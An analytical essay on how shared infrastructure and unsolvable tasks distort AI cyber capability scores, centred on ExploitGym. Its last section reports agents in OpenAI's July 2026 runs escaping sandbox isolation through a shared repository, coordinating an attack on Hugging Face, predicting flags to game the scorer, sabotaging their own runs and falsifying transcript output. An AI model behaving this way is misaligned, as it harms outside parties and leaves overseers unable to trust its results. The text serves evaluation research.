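# Validity of AI cyber capability evaluations when runs share infrastructure or carry state

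## What a cyber test score measures and what can distort it

AI cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI agent can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. Testers give the agent a task, let it work until it submits an answer or reaches a limit, and record a pass or a fail. Each attempt at a task, from a fresh start, is called a run, and the agent's score is the share of runs that pass.

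Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that benchmark results shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. In cybersecurity, a developer has to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and which requests it should refuse. The developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards if the score understates its capability, or withhold a useful tool from network defenders if the score overstates it.

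### Challenges, exploits and ranges

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) come from competitions between human security teams. The player exploits a flaw in a program, website or cipher to retrieve a secret string, the flag, which proves the break-in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such challenges from four competitions. The first human team to solve the easiest one took 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. A typical challenge tests one skill in a self-contained setting, so it is easy to mark but gives only weak evidence of how a model would perform in a long intrusion. The best models now do well on hard challenges too. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the Anthropic model passed 73% of attempts at AISI's own expert-level challenges,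 which no model could complete before April 2025.

Exploitation benchmarks give the agent a flaw in real software, which it must turn into an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks, supplies a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the bug. The agent must extend that input into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. Other benchmarks built on real flaws, such as CyberGym, only require the agent to reproduce the bug.

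Cyber ranges are simulated networks of many machines, where the agent has to chain together steps such as finding a way in, collecting passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open set of eight ranges with 156 internal machines. AISI cautions that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one is evidence only about weakly defended networks.

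### One run, from prompt to score

MOTP, one of the Cybench challenges, involves a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and limits (Kirgis and colleagues call it the scaffold). It starts the run by sending the model a prompt to capture the flag on a server, with some files to start from. The model replies with a command. The harness executes the command inside a sandbox, the restricted computer environment that should contain the run, and returns the output to the model. In Cybench, the sandbox is a container with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing.

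From there the agent can reach the target, the system it has to attack. In MOTP the target is a server with the same code as the agent's local files, except that the local copy holds a dummy flag and only the server holds the real one. The intended route, meaning the solution the designers had in mind, is for the agent to notice login details in the source files, spot a mistake in the password check and combine the two.

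The loop of commands and outputs ends when the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget of time, money or tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). A scorer then decides whether the run passed. Cybench's scorer is a program that compares the submitted string with the answer key. It also awards the point if the real flag appears in the output of any command. It ignores the rest of the transcript, which records everything the agent did. ExploitGym is stricter. After an agent captures a flag, a second AI agent reads the transcript and judges whether the exploit used the flaw that the task supplied.

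A model's score depends on its compute budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For all ten, the number of passes was still rising at the cap. A fail therefore means only that the model did not solve the task within that budget, and a score has no clear meaning unless the budget is stated. Most readers want the score to measure individual capability, which is what one agent achieves within a stated budget without help from other runs.

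### Two assumptions behind the average

An average score over runs measures an agent's individual capability only if every pass means the agent solved the task by the intended route and no run affects another.

The intended-route assumption can fail in both directions. An agent can fail because a task is impossible or pass by taking a shortcut, and neither result measures its skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the assumption into task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question) and outcome validity (a positive result indicates success). One of their examples is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes some requests no agent should be able to fulfil. A dummy agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o.

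Security tests are more prone to unintended passes than most tests, because the skill under test is finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the test is itself a computer system with weaknesses. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) concludes that breaking the benchmark can be easier than solving it. An unintended pass can also happen without cheating. In one of the paper's invented examples, an agent writes a testing tool that has a bug, the tool crashes, and the scorer credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target.

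Statisticians call the assumption that runs do not affect one another "no interference". David Cox defined it in 1958 as the condition that the observation on one unit does not depend on which treatments the other units receive. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) gives the example of farm trials, where the treatment on one plot can affect the crop on the next, and a fallow row between them sometimes solves the problem. Donald Rubin later made the condition one half of his "stable unit treatment value assumption". *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes the potential outcomes of each unit i as Yᵢ(1) under treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it, which already assumes that other units' treatments do not affect unit i's outcome.

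In a cyber test, the unit is a run and the treatment is the agent that carries it out. Let Yᵢ(a) be 1 if run i passes with agent a and 0 if it fails. If another run can leave a password on a shared server or crash the target, Yᵢ also depends on what the other runs did, and "agent a's result on this task" is no longer a single quantity. Rubin's assumption, in the 1986 wording that *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes, also rules out versions of a treatment that the analysis does not represent, such as the same model run on machines of different speeds.

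Requiring that runs not interfere with each other is weaker than requiring that they be statistically independent. Two runs of one model may fail at the same point because of the same weakness in the model, which makes their results correlated even though neither run affected the other.

Interference happens in practice. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND ran Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models on capture-the-flag challenges. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. The researchers treat this as a finding about attackers, who could exploit systems that others have already partly broken into. It also distorts measurement, because the later run's time and cost understate what that model would have needed alone. This is carry-over, the form of interference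 in which something left by an earlier run changes the result of a later one.

### The score as a sum

A short identity shows how these faults enter the score:

S = s·c + f

S is the observed pass rate, and s is the share of tasks that an agent could complete by the intended route. The remaining tasks are unsolvable. The individual capability that the test is supposed to measure is c, the chance that an unaided agent solves a solvable task within the budget. The share of all tasks that the agent passes only by an unintended route is f. If the agent took a shortcut on a task that it would have solved anyway, that pass is already counted in s·c, so f excludes it.

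Suppose two agents take the same test of 100 tasks, of which 20 are unsolvable.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | 80 | 80 |
| c, chance of solving a solvable task | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tasks solved by the intended route | 40 | 24 |
| Tasks passed only by an unintended route | 0 | 16 |
| S, observed pass rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The scores are equal, yet A is far more capable than B. Anyone who reads S as if it were c makes an error of

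S − c = f − (1 − s)·c

which is −0.10 for A and +0.10 for B. Unsolvable tasks pull the score down, unintended passes push it up, and the sign of the total depends on which effect is larger. The two can also cancel, so a plausible score is no evidence that the test was sound.

Fixing only one fault may not help. Suppose the testers find and delete the 20 unsolvable tasks. A's score becomes 40 out of 80, which is correct. If B's 16 unintended passes were all on the deleted tasks, B drops to 24 out of 80, which is also correct. But if they were all on solvable tasks, B rises to 40 out of 80 and still ties with A. The testers would have to read the transcripts to tell these cases apart. Even then, removing every shortcut pass gives only a lower bound on s·c, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

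The same terms describe interference between runs. If an agent passes because of something another run did, that pass counts toward f. If an earlier run has crashed a target, the next run can't solve the task, which lowers s. When many runs compete for one machine, each gets less done within the time limit, so the test measures c for a smaller budget than the stated one. Faults in the scorer can also distort results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a task suite from the evaluation group METR, that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low.

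There is no reason to expect f to stay constant as models improve. If Abdelnabi and colleagues are right that cheating and competence in this field draw on the same ability, a stronger agent will tend to have a higher c and more ways to pass without the skill being tested. A test that gave accurate scores for last year's models may then overstate the ability of this year's.

### Averages, repeated attempts and error

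Testers summarise repeated runs in two main ways. The average success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of runs. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a single task with a chance p of success per attempt, and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, an average success rate of 30%. If the true chance of finishing were 30% per attempt, three attempts would produce at least one finish about 66% of the time, and ten attempts about 97%. The average is closer to what a user can expect from one try, while pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again.

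To get pass@k for a set of tasks, evaluators have to calculate it for each task and then average the results. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate and its pass@3 are both 50%. Putting the 50% average into the formula would give 87.5%. More attempts don't help with an unsolvable task unless the agent finds an unintended route.

Papers label and define their scores differently, so a reader has to check the definition each time. Liu and colleagues plot both the average and the maximum over three runs and call both Pass@3. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only when at least two of its attempts succeed, which guards against a single lucky success. They then report separately how often the model solves those tasks.

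Noise is the random part of the error. The same agent on the same task may pick a different first command from one run to the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe how small early differences compound into different outcomes. Averaging over more runs reduces noise. With a true success rate of 30%, the typical error of the average is about 14 percentage points over ten independent runs and about 1.4 over a thousand.

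Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more runs do not reduce it. If Agents A and B each repeated the test a thousand times, both their average scores would converge on 40%.

When state carries over between runs, adding runs can distort the average success rate further. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task alone, and the server is never reset, so every run after the first success also succeeds. The expected average success rate is 26% over five sequential runs and 82% over fifty, although the agent is no better. The chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is still 41%, the same as on a clean server, because the first success had no help. If failed runs also leave useful partial progress behind, as in the RAND tests, pass@k rises along with the average.

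## ExploitGym: tasks that cannot be solved

Wang and colleagues published ExploitGym in May 2026 and built its tasks from bugs in real software. Some of those bugs can crash a program but do not let an attacker take it over, so some tasks cannot be solved by the intended route. Wang and colleagues have no complete list of these tasks. When an agent fails an ExploitGym task, the cause may therefore be the agent or the task.

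### Building tasks from real bugs

Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs ("userspace" software) from 161 projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg. Another 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Most of the userspace bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and recording the ones that make them misbehave. The V8 bugs come from another Google fuzzing system and from reports that people filed. The kernel bugs come from a third fuzzing system, syzbot, and from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects working exploits for the Linux kernel. Each kernelCTF entry includes an exploit, which proves that the task can be solved, but the authors have no such proof for the benchmark as a whole.

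For each task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. ExploitGym checked these inputs, and for V8 it kept the 185 of 403 candidates that could be validated. This screening showed that the bugs are real, but not that an attacker could exploit them.

ExploitGym can switch standard defences on or off. One defence places code and data at random addresses so an attacker cannot predict where they are. Another puts a secret value in memory to detect certain kinds of overwriting. V8 also has a built-in barrier that limits which memory a corrupted object can reach. Whether a task is solvable depends on both the bug and these settings.

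A run counts as a success only if it passes both the flag check and the AI judge's check of the route. The blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes the instruction to the agents, which required the exploit to use the supplied bug for something substantial, such as reading or writing memory. Triggering the bug and then breaking in through an unrelated one did not count.

### Results within two hours

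In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit and the defences off. The authors then switched the defences on and reran each agent on only the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
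| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the supplied bug, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 that way. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. In a few runs, it decided that the supplied bug was unexploitable and looked for another way in. Wang and colleagues regard these break-ins as a sign of capability, and they are right that a real attacker would not care which bug worked. But the test is meant to measure whether an agent can exploit a particular bug, and for that purpose these runs are failures.

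The second check seems reliable. ExploitGym compares its AI judges with human reviewers on 58 runs, 28 of which the humans rejected. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 rejected runs and agreed with the humans on the rest. Only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be exploits of unrelated bugs, which is too few to matter here.

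With the defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 29% of the tasks it had solved with them off, and GPT-5.5 still solved 18%. Some of the other tasks may have become harder, and others may have become impossible, because a defence can block every exploit that a particular bug would otherwise allow. The results do not show which tasks became impossible. They also exclude any task that an agent failed in its only attempt with the defences off but might have solved in a second attempt with them on.

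### Why a real bug may have no exploit

Most of ExploitGym's bugs are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside. To exploit one, an attacker must first use it to read or change memory of their choice, then redirect the program to run their code. This requires some control over where in memory the error occurs and what it changes. If a bug can only make the program access an invalid address, the operating system shuts the program down, so the attacker can only cause a crash.

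*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder from executing one faulty line of code to full control of the target, and criticises tests that count a crash as a successful exploit. ExploitGym avoids that mistake by requiring full control, but some bugs don't allow it.

OSS-Fuzz runs programs with extra checks that stop them at the first memory error, so its fuzzing reports show that an error happened but not how far an attacker could get by exploiting it. ExploitGym had to rebuild the userspace programs without those checks before anyone could try to exploit them.

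Unsolvable tasks are also hard to recognise by looking at them. In one V8 task, the supplied input crashed only a special debugging version of the engine and produced a harmless error message on the version the agent had to attack. GPT-5.4 nevertheless found another way to trigger the bug and had a working exploit after 71 minutes. With the defences turned back on, it could no longer exploit the bug.

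### How many tasks are solvable

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from bugs that nobody could exploit, but they don't say how many. The writer of the *Brief notes* post emailed them, and they estimated that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. The post does not explain how they arrived at this figure, and it counts 869 tasks, the size of the public release, rather than the paper's 898. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) links to the post where it defines an impossible task, so it adds no independent evidence for the estimate.

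The estimate changes Mythos Preview's result considerably. Because the judge rejects nearly all unintended passes, f in the identity from the previous section is close to zero, and individual capability c is roughly the observed pass rate S divided by the solvable share s:

S = 157 / 898 = 17.5%

c = 157 / (0.70 × 898) = 25.0%, if 70% of tasks are solvable

c = 157 / (0.60 × 898) = 29.1%, if 60% are solvable

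For GPT-5.5, the same calculation raises 13.4% to between 19 and 22%.

Without the email, the evidence would allow a much wider range for Mythos Preview's two-hour success rate on solvable tasks. All the agents together solved 190 different tasks within two hours. Separate runs that gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task raise the total to 239, so at least 27% of the tasks are solvable. Mythos Preview's rate would be 66% if only those 239 tasks were solvable and 17.5% if every task were. The narrower range of 25 to 29% depends entirely on the authors' judgement.

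Without the second check, counting flags alone would have given Mythos Preview 226 out of 898, or 25.2%. That happens to fall inside the range because passes by other routes would have almost exactly offset the unsolvable tasks. The same count gives 23.4% for GPT-5.5, which is above its range and would have overstated its score.

### Levels, ceilings and rankings

If 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution, a perfect agent would score only 60 to 70%. As models approach that ceiling, their scores will level off, and a reader who takes 100% as the maximum may conclude that progress has slowed. Models may already be approaching it. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 42.4% for that model and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual six-hour limit. Taken at face value, Astra's score would mean it solved 61 to 71% of the solvable tasks.

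However, taking these scores at face value may be a mistake, because OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether they include the check on the route. METR understands that OpenAI left the check out of its July 2026 runs, in which agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. If OpenAI also counted flags alone in September, unintended passes would have raised the score. The ceiling of 60 to 70% would also not apply, because an agent can capture a flag by another route even when the supplied bug is useless. In the original experiment, GPT-5.5 captured 43% of its flags by another route.

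Unsolvable tasks do not change the ranking of models that attempt the same set. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, a ratio of 1.31 regardless of the denominator used for both. But the ranking can change depending on whether flags or successes are counted. GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Opus 4.7 but had fewer successes. Mythos Preview also received an extra file of instructions, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may not be entirely due to the model.

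Comparisons between kinds of software are less reliable. Mythos Preview solved 21% of both the userspace and the V8 tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 14% and 15%. Wang and colleagues conclude that V8 is substantially harder to exploit than userspace programs because the agents had fewer successes there, but there are also far fewer V8 tasks. Both models did worse on the kernel, where Mythos Preview solved 6% and GPT-5.5 solved 11%. Nobody has published the share of solvable tasks in each group, so part of that drop could come from kernel bugs that cannot be exploited. Within V8, the agents did better on bugs that people had reported than on bugs found by fuzzing. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear exploitable impact. If so, the gap is partly a difference in how many of the tasks can be solved.

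### What a failed run can mean

Wang and colleagues list refusals, misuse of tools and unexploitable bugs among the possible causes of failure. Their time and cost figures help tell some of these apart.

| Model | Minutes per successful run | Minutes per run, all tasks | Cost per successful run | Cost per run, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.7 | 102.1 | not reported | not reported |
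| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 69.8 | $22.99 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1 | 103.5 | $12.20 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1 | 66.7 | $8.08 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.1 | 75.6 | $8.56 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.1 | 14.4 | $8.64 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.3 | 118.0 | $3.75 | $6.39 |

Some runs fail because they reach the time limit. This happened to GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and to Mythos Preview on 24%. GLM-5.1 averaged 118 minutes of the 120 allowed, so nearly all its failures must have been of this kind. A longer time limit may turn some of these failures into passes. In the six-hour runs, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks long after the first two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

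An agent may also refuse the task. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times, even though the developers' cyber safeguards had been turned off for the evaluation. OpenAI's default filters, when turned back on for GPT-5.5, blocked 88% of runs before the agent had used any tools, and none of the other runs made progress towards an exploit. A score from those runs would reflect the safeguards and give almost no information about what GPT-5.5 can do without them.

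Opus 4.7 mostly gave up early. It is the only model in the table whose average run was shorter and cheaper than its average successful run. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged the bug unexploitable. They say they made an exception for Opus 4.7, running it below its highest reasoning setting, because of these early stops.

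Giving up is the right decision on an unsolvable task, but it earns no credit. Opus 4.7 can't have been right to give up every time, because it failed 183 tasks that another agent solved within the same two hours. It succeeded on seven tasks and the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15, but this is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is worse at writing exploits, because it may just give up sooner.

The remaining failures are the hardest to interpret. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks, captured the flag by another route on 90 and ran out of time on about 323. If these groups do not overlap, about 365 runs ended early without a flag. The paper's estimate implies between 269 and 359 unsolvable tasks. The counts are similar, but it would be a mistake to assume that the runs that ended early were the ones on unsolvable tasks, because an agent can spend two hours on an impossible task or abandon a solvable one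 after ten minutes.

### Removing or identifying unsolvable tasks

Testers could keep only the tasks for which someone has an exploit. The kernelCTF tasks already qualify, but they cover only the kernel, and their published exploits may be in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to reject copies of known public exploits, which helps only if the judge detects the copy. They also point out that most tasks lack complete solutions, which offers some protection against this contamination.

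Keeping only tasks with known exploits also favours easier bugs. Mythos Preview solved 101 (75%) of the 134 tasks that at least one other agent had solved within two hours, but its rate on all the solvable tasks was probably 25 to 29%. If the paper's estimate is roughly correct, most of the solvable tasks are ones that no agent solved within two hours, and a test that dropped them would lose its hardest tasks.

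Recent bugs reduce the risk that a model has seen the answer, but there has been less time to find out whether they are exploitable. OpenAI was worried about contamination in older tests, so it built a set of 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026. It warns that some of them may not be exploitable under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Astra scored 39% on this set. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted bug and no set route. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, "Elite". Those scores alone don't show whether the Elite challenges are very hard or impossible.

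Experts could certify the tasks instead. One working exploit proves that a task is solvable, but repeated failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, as GPT-5.4's success with an apparently harmless bug illustrates. Certifying all 898 tasks would take an enormous amount of skilled work, and a random sample would take much less. If experts examined 100 tasks and found 65 solvable, the estimated overall share would be 65%, give or take about 9 percentage points, plus any expert error. That is no more precise than the paper's current estimate, but others could check the method. Sampling would correct the average but would not identify the unsolvable tasks outside the sample.

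A third option is to let agents report that a task is impossible. This would separate agents that give up from agents that run out of time, and give agents something legitimate to submit when a task is impossible. But if a correct report earned a full point, an agent that called every task impossible would score 30 to 40%, well above Mythos Preview's 17.5%. The dummy agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks benefited from the same kind of flaw. Testers could avoid this by keeping the reports out of the main score. A report of "impossible" on a task with a known exploit is certainly wrong, so testers could use the rate of these errors to judge how far to trust the agent's other reports. Tasks that several reliable agents call impossible would be good candidates for expert review.

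The ladder that Lee and Brumley propose would reduce this problem. If a bug lets an attacker read memory but never run code, an agent that reads memory has shown some skill. A scorer that records each rung would give it credit, whereas ExploitGym marks the run as a failure. Testers would still need to know the highest rung each bug allows before they could attribute a low result to the agent.

### Deliberately impossible tests

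When designers know a task is impossible, any pass is either unintended or a scoring error. Testers can therefore use such tasks as controls and to measure f directly.

OpenAI has built a related test from ExploitGym, but its tasks are not all known to be impossible. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose some of the hardest tasks and planted a second flag in systems outside the assigned target. An agent that attacked those systems had gone beyond its task. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra captured the real flag legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so at least one of the tasks was solvable. OpenAI describes the set as containing "the most difficult or impossible tasks" but doesn't say which are impossible, so the test shows how the models behave when they are stuck, not how many tasks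 are impossible.

OpenAI's announcement also lists a score of 100% for Astra on "Impossible ExploitGym", with no definition and no result for any other model. The score appears among the alignment results, so it may be the share of runs in which Astra stayed within its instructions or reported that it couldn't solve the task. It almost certainly isn't the share of tasks that Astra solved by the intended route, since the tasks are impossible.

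Agents may also realise what kind of test they are taking. In the planted-flag test, Astra often reasoned about whether its task was deliberately impossible. An agent that suspects this may stop sooner, or behave better, than it would on a task that was impossible by accident.

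## OpenAI's July 2026 runs: separate agents that worked together

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs to measure how well its models could write exploits. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone. But the sandboxes all installed software from the same server, and the agents found they could use it to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

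Because the agents worked together, a pass or a fail no longer measured what one agent could do without help. Most of what is known about them comes from two reports. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The other report came from an investigation by METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The reports are not fully independent, because METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI drew on METR's findings.

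### From a note in May to a message board in July

The shared server was a package repository, a store of software that let agents install tools without connecting to the internet. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. OpenAI explains that it had given all the agents the same login, so they did not have to exploit a vulnerability to do this.

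Agents were also using the repository as a message board during ExploitGym runs in June. OpenAI's staff found this activity through a security alert on 27 June, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the volume of agent activity caused an outage. An outage is also a form of interference between runs, since a run that needs a package during the outage may fail because of other runs' activity.

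On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a newly built repository, which it says erased the old messages, and removed the shared login from new runs. It allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages. METR describes two message boards from that day, and the second became the main one. Three hours after the first message there, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

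The attack on Hugging Face involved two models. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which runs the board reached

Agents were more likely to end up on the board when they were stuck. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A stuck agent was more likely to search its surroundings, and the repository was one of the few things it could reach.

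A rough calculation shows why this matters for the score. OpenAI has not published the number of runs, so suppose there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks. Suppose also that 93% of the 1,200 agents on the board had tasks that no model has solved.

| Tasks | Runs | Agents on the board | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 never solved | 4,410 | 1,116 | 25% |
| 700 others | 15,590 | 84 | 0.5% |
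| All 898 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |

On these assumptions, contact between agents could move the overall average by at most six percentage points, and by less if there were more runs. The results on the hardest tasks would be much less reliable, and those tasks matter most for deciding whether a new model can do something earlier ones could not.

OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to take part on the board. This undermines the kind of comparison between token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues made. If OpenAI plotted its July scores against budget, any rise could come partly from the extra tokens and partly from the extra contact with other agents.

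### Pooled work and inherited notes

Much of the early discussion on the board was about solving tasks without cheating. According to METR, agents with the same task sometimes formed teams to solve it or to cheat on it. When agents share a solution, their attempts are no longer independent. Suppose three agents each have a 20% chance of solving the same task alone. If the first to succeed posts its exploit and the others copy it, all three pass whenever any one of them would have passed alone. The average success rate rises from 20% to 49%, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts.

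ExploitGym's AI judge might not catch this collaboration. Three agents can write an exploit together that still uses the supplied bug, so a pass by the intended route may be weak evidence of what one agent can do alone.

Later runs also inherited work from earlier ones. About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent's reasoning shows that it skipped inspecting one piece of source code because the notes already covered it. A cost or time figure for the second run would leave out what the first run spent on that work.

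The newcomer then became a coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that traced back to it, directly or through other agents. The transcript of each of these agents' runs records only part of the work behind the run's result.

Working with other agents did not always improve a run's chances of success. An agent that uses its budget on another agent's assignment has less left for its own task. Agents also overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to wait and acted on wrong theories others had posted. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The board may therefore have lowered some results and raised others.

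### Runs that agents gave up and runs that stopped early

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They were trying to learn how the scorer worked. An agent loses its tools when it submits an answer, so it cannot use what it learns from watching its own run being scored, but other agents can. Several agents left behind programs that would report to the board after they had submitted, although a malfunction could have spoiled their own scores. Others tried to take down their own targets to see what would replace them, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their tasks if nothing did.

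Agents usually asked those with little budget left to run these experiments, but one agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs backed out. It deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

A scorer would record most of these sacrificed runs as failures, but only those that would otherwise have passed lowered the score. There were probably very few of these, since most of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved. The score would fall further on a benchmark where stuck agents had a good chance of recovering.

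Many other runs ended for reasons unrelated to their tasks. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. They came from two batches with different starting times, and they included all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, so METR thinks an outside process probably killed them before they could submit. It did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this and does not know the cause.

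An interrupted run is neither a pass nor a fail in the usual sense. Counting these runs as failures would understate what the agents could do within their full budgets. Dropping them would also distort the result, because the agents that stopped were not a random sample of the agents tested.

Technical resets caused a smaller problem. Occasionally, a run's container returned to an earlier state and the agent lost its memory of recent work, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. METR found one agent that noticed messages it had written but could not remember sending. Such an agent could learn from its own erased work, so information could carry over even within a single run.

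### Passes that needed no exploit

Within hours of the main board opening, agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. One agent took the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the one they had predicted. After that, any agent on the board could produce the flag for its own task without attacking anything.

According to METR, OpenAI's configuration checked only whether the flag was correct. An agent could therefore have passed any task, even an impossible one, by submitting the predicted flag. In the identity S = s·c + f, unintended passes (f) could have made up the whole difference between genuine success and a score of 100%.

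The agents did not know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a judge would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in another way. Many considered an agent disqualified once it had seen its predicted flag, and some warned newcomers not to look. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer discouraged them from submitting the predicted flags more than the scorer itself did.

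METR did not carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, so the number of false passes is unknown. OpenAI counts 198 tasks as never solved. If that count includes the July runs, and if "correct" simply means that the flag matched, then no agent submitted its predicted flag on any of those tasks. OpenAI does not say whether either condition holds, and it may have left the July runs out of the count or applied a stricter standard afterwards.

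The same count gives some reason to suspect unintended passes elsewhere. It implies that for each of 700 tasks, at least one model has produced a correct answer. But ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the benchmark's tasks, or 539 to 629, are solvable. If both figures are right, models have passed between 71 and 161 tasks that no one can solve by the intended route. Alternatively, the estimate may be too low, since newer models may have found exploits that the developers thought impossible.

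### Altered transcripts

Testers would need the transcripts to pick out the genuine passes, but the transcripts were also unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the roughly 1,300 it reviewed, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its AI classifiers missed some cases.

The alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears in the transcript with a different word as its output. METR did not see any agent use the technique to fake a whole exploit, and found none that had succeeded in editing earlier parts of its transcript. It cannot rule out more careful alterations that it missed.

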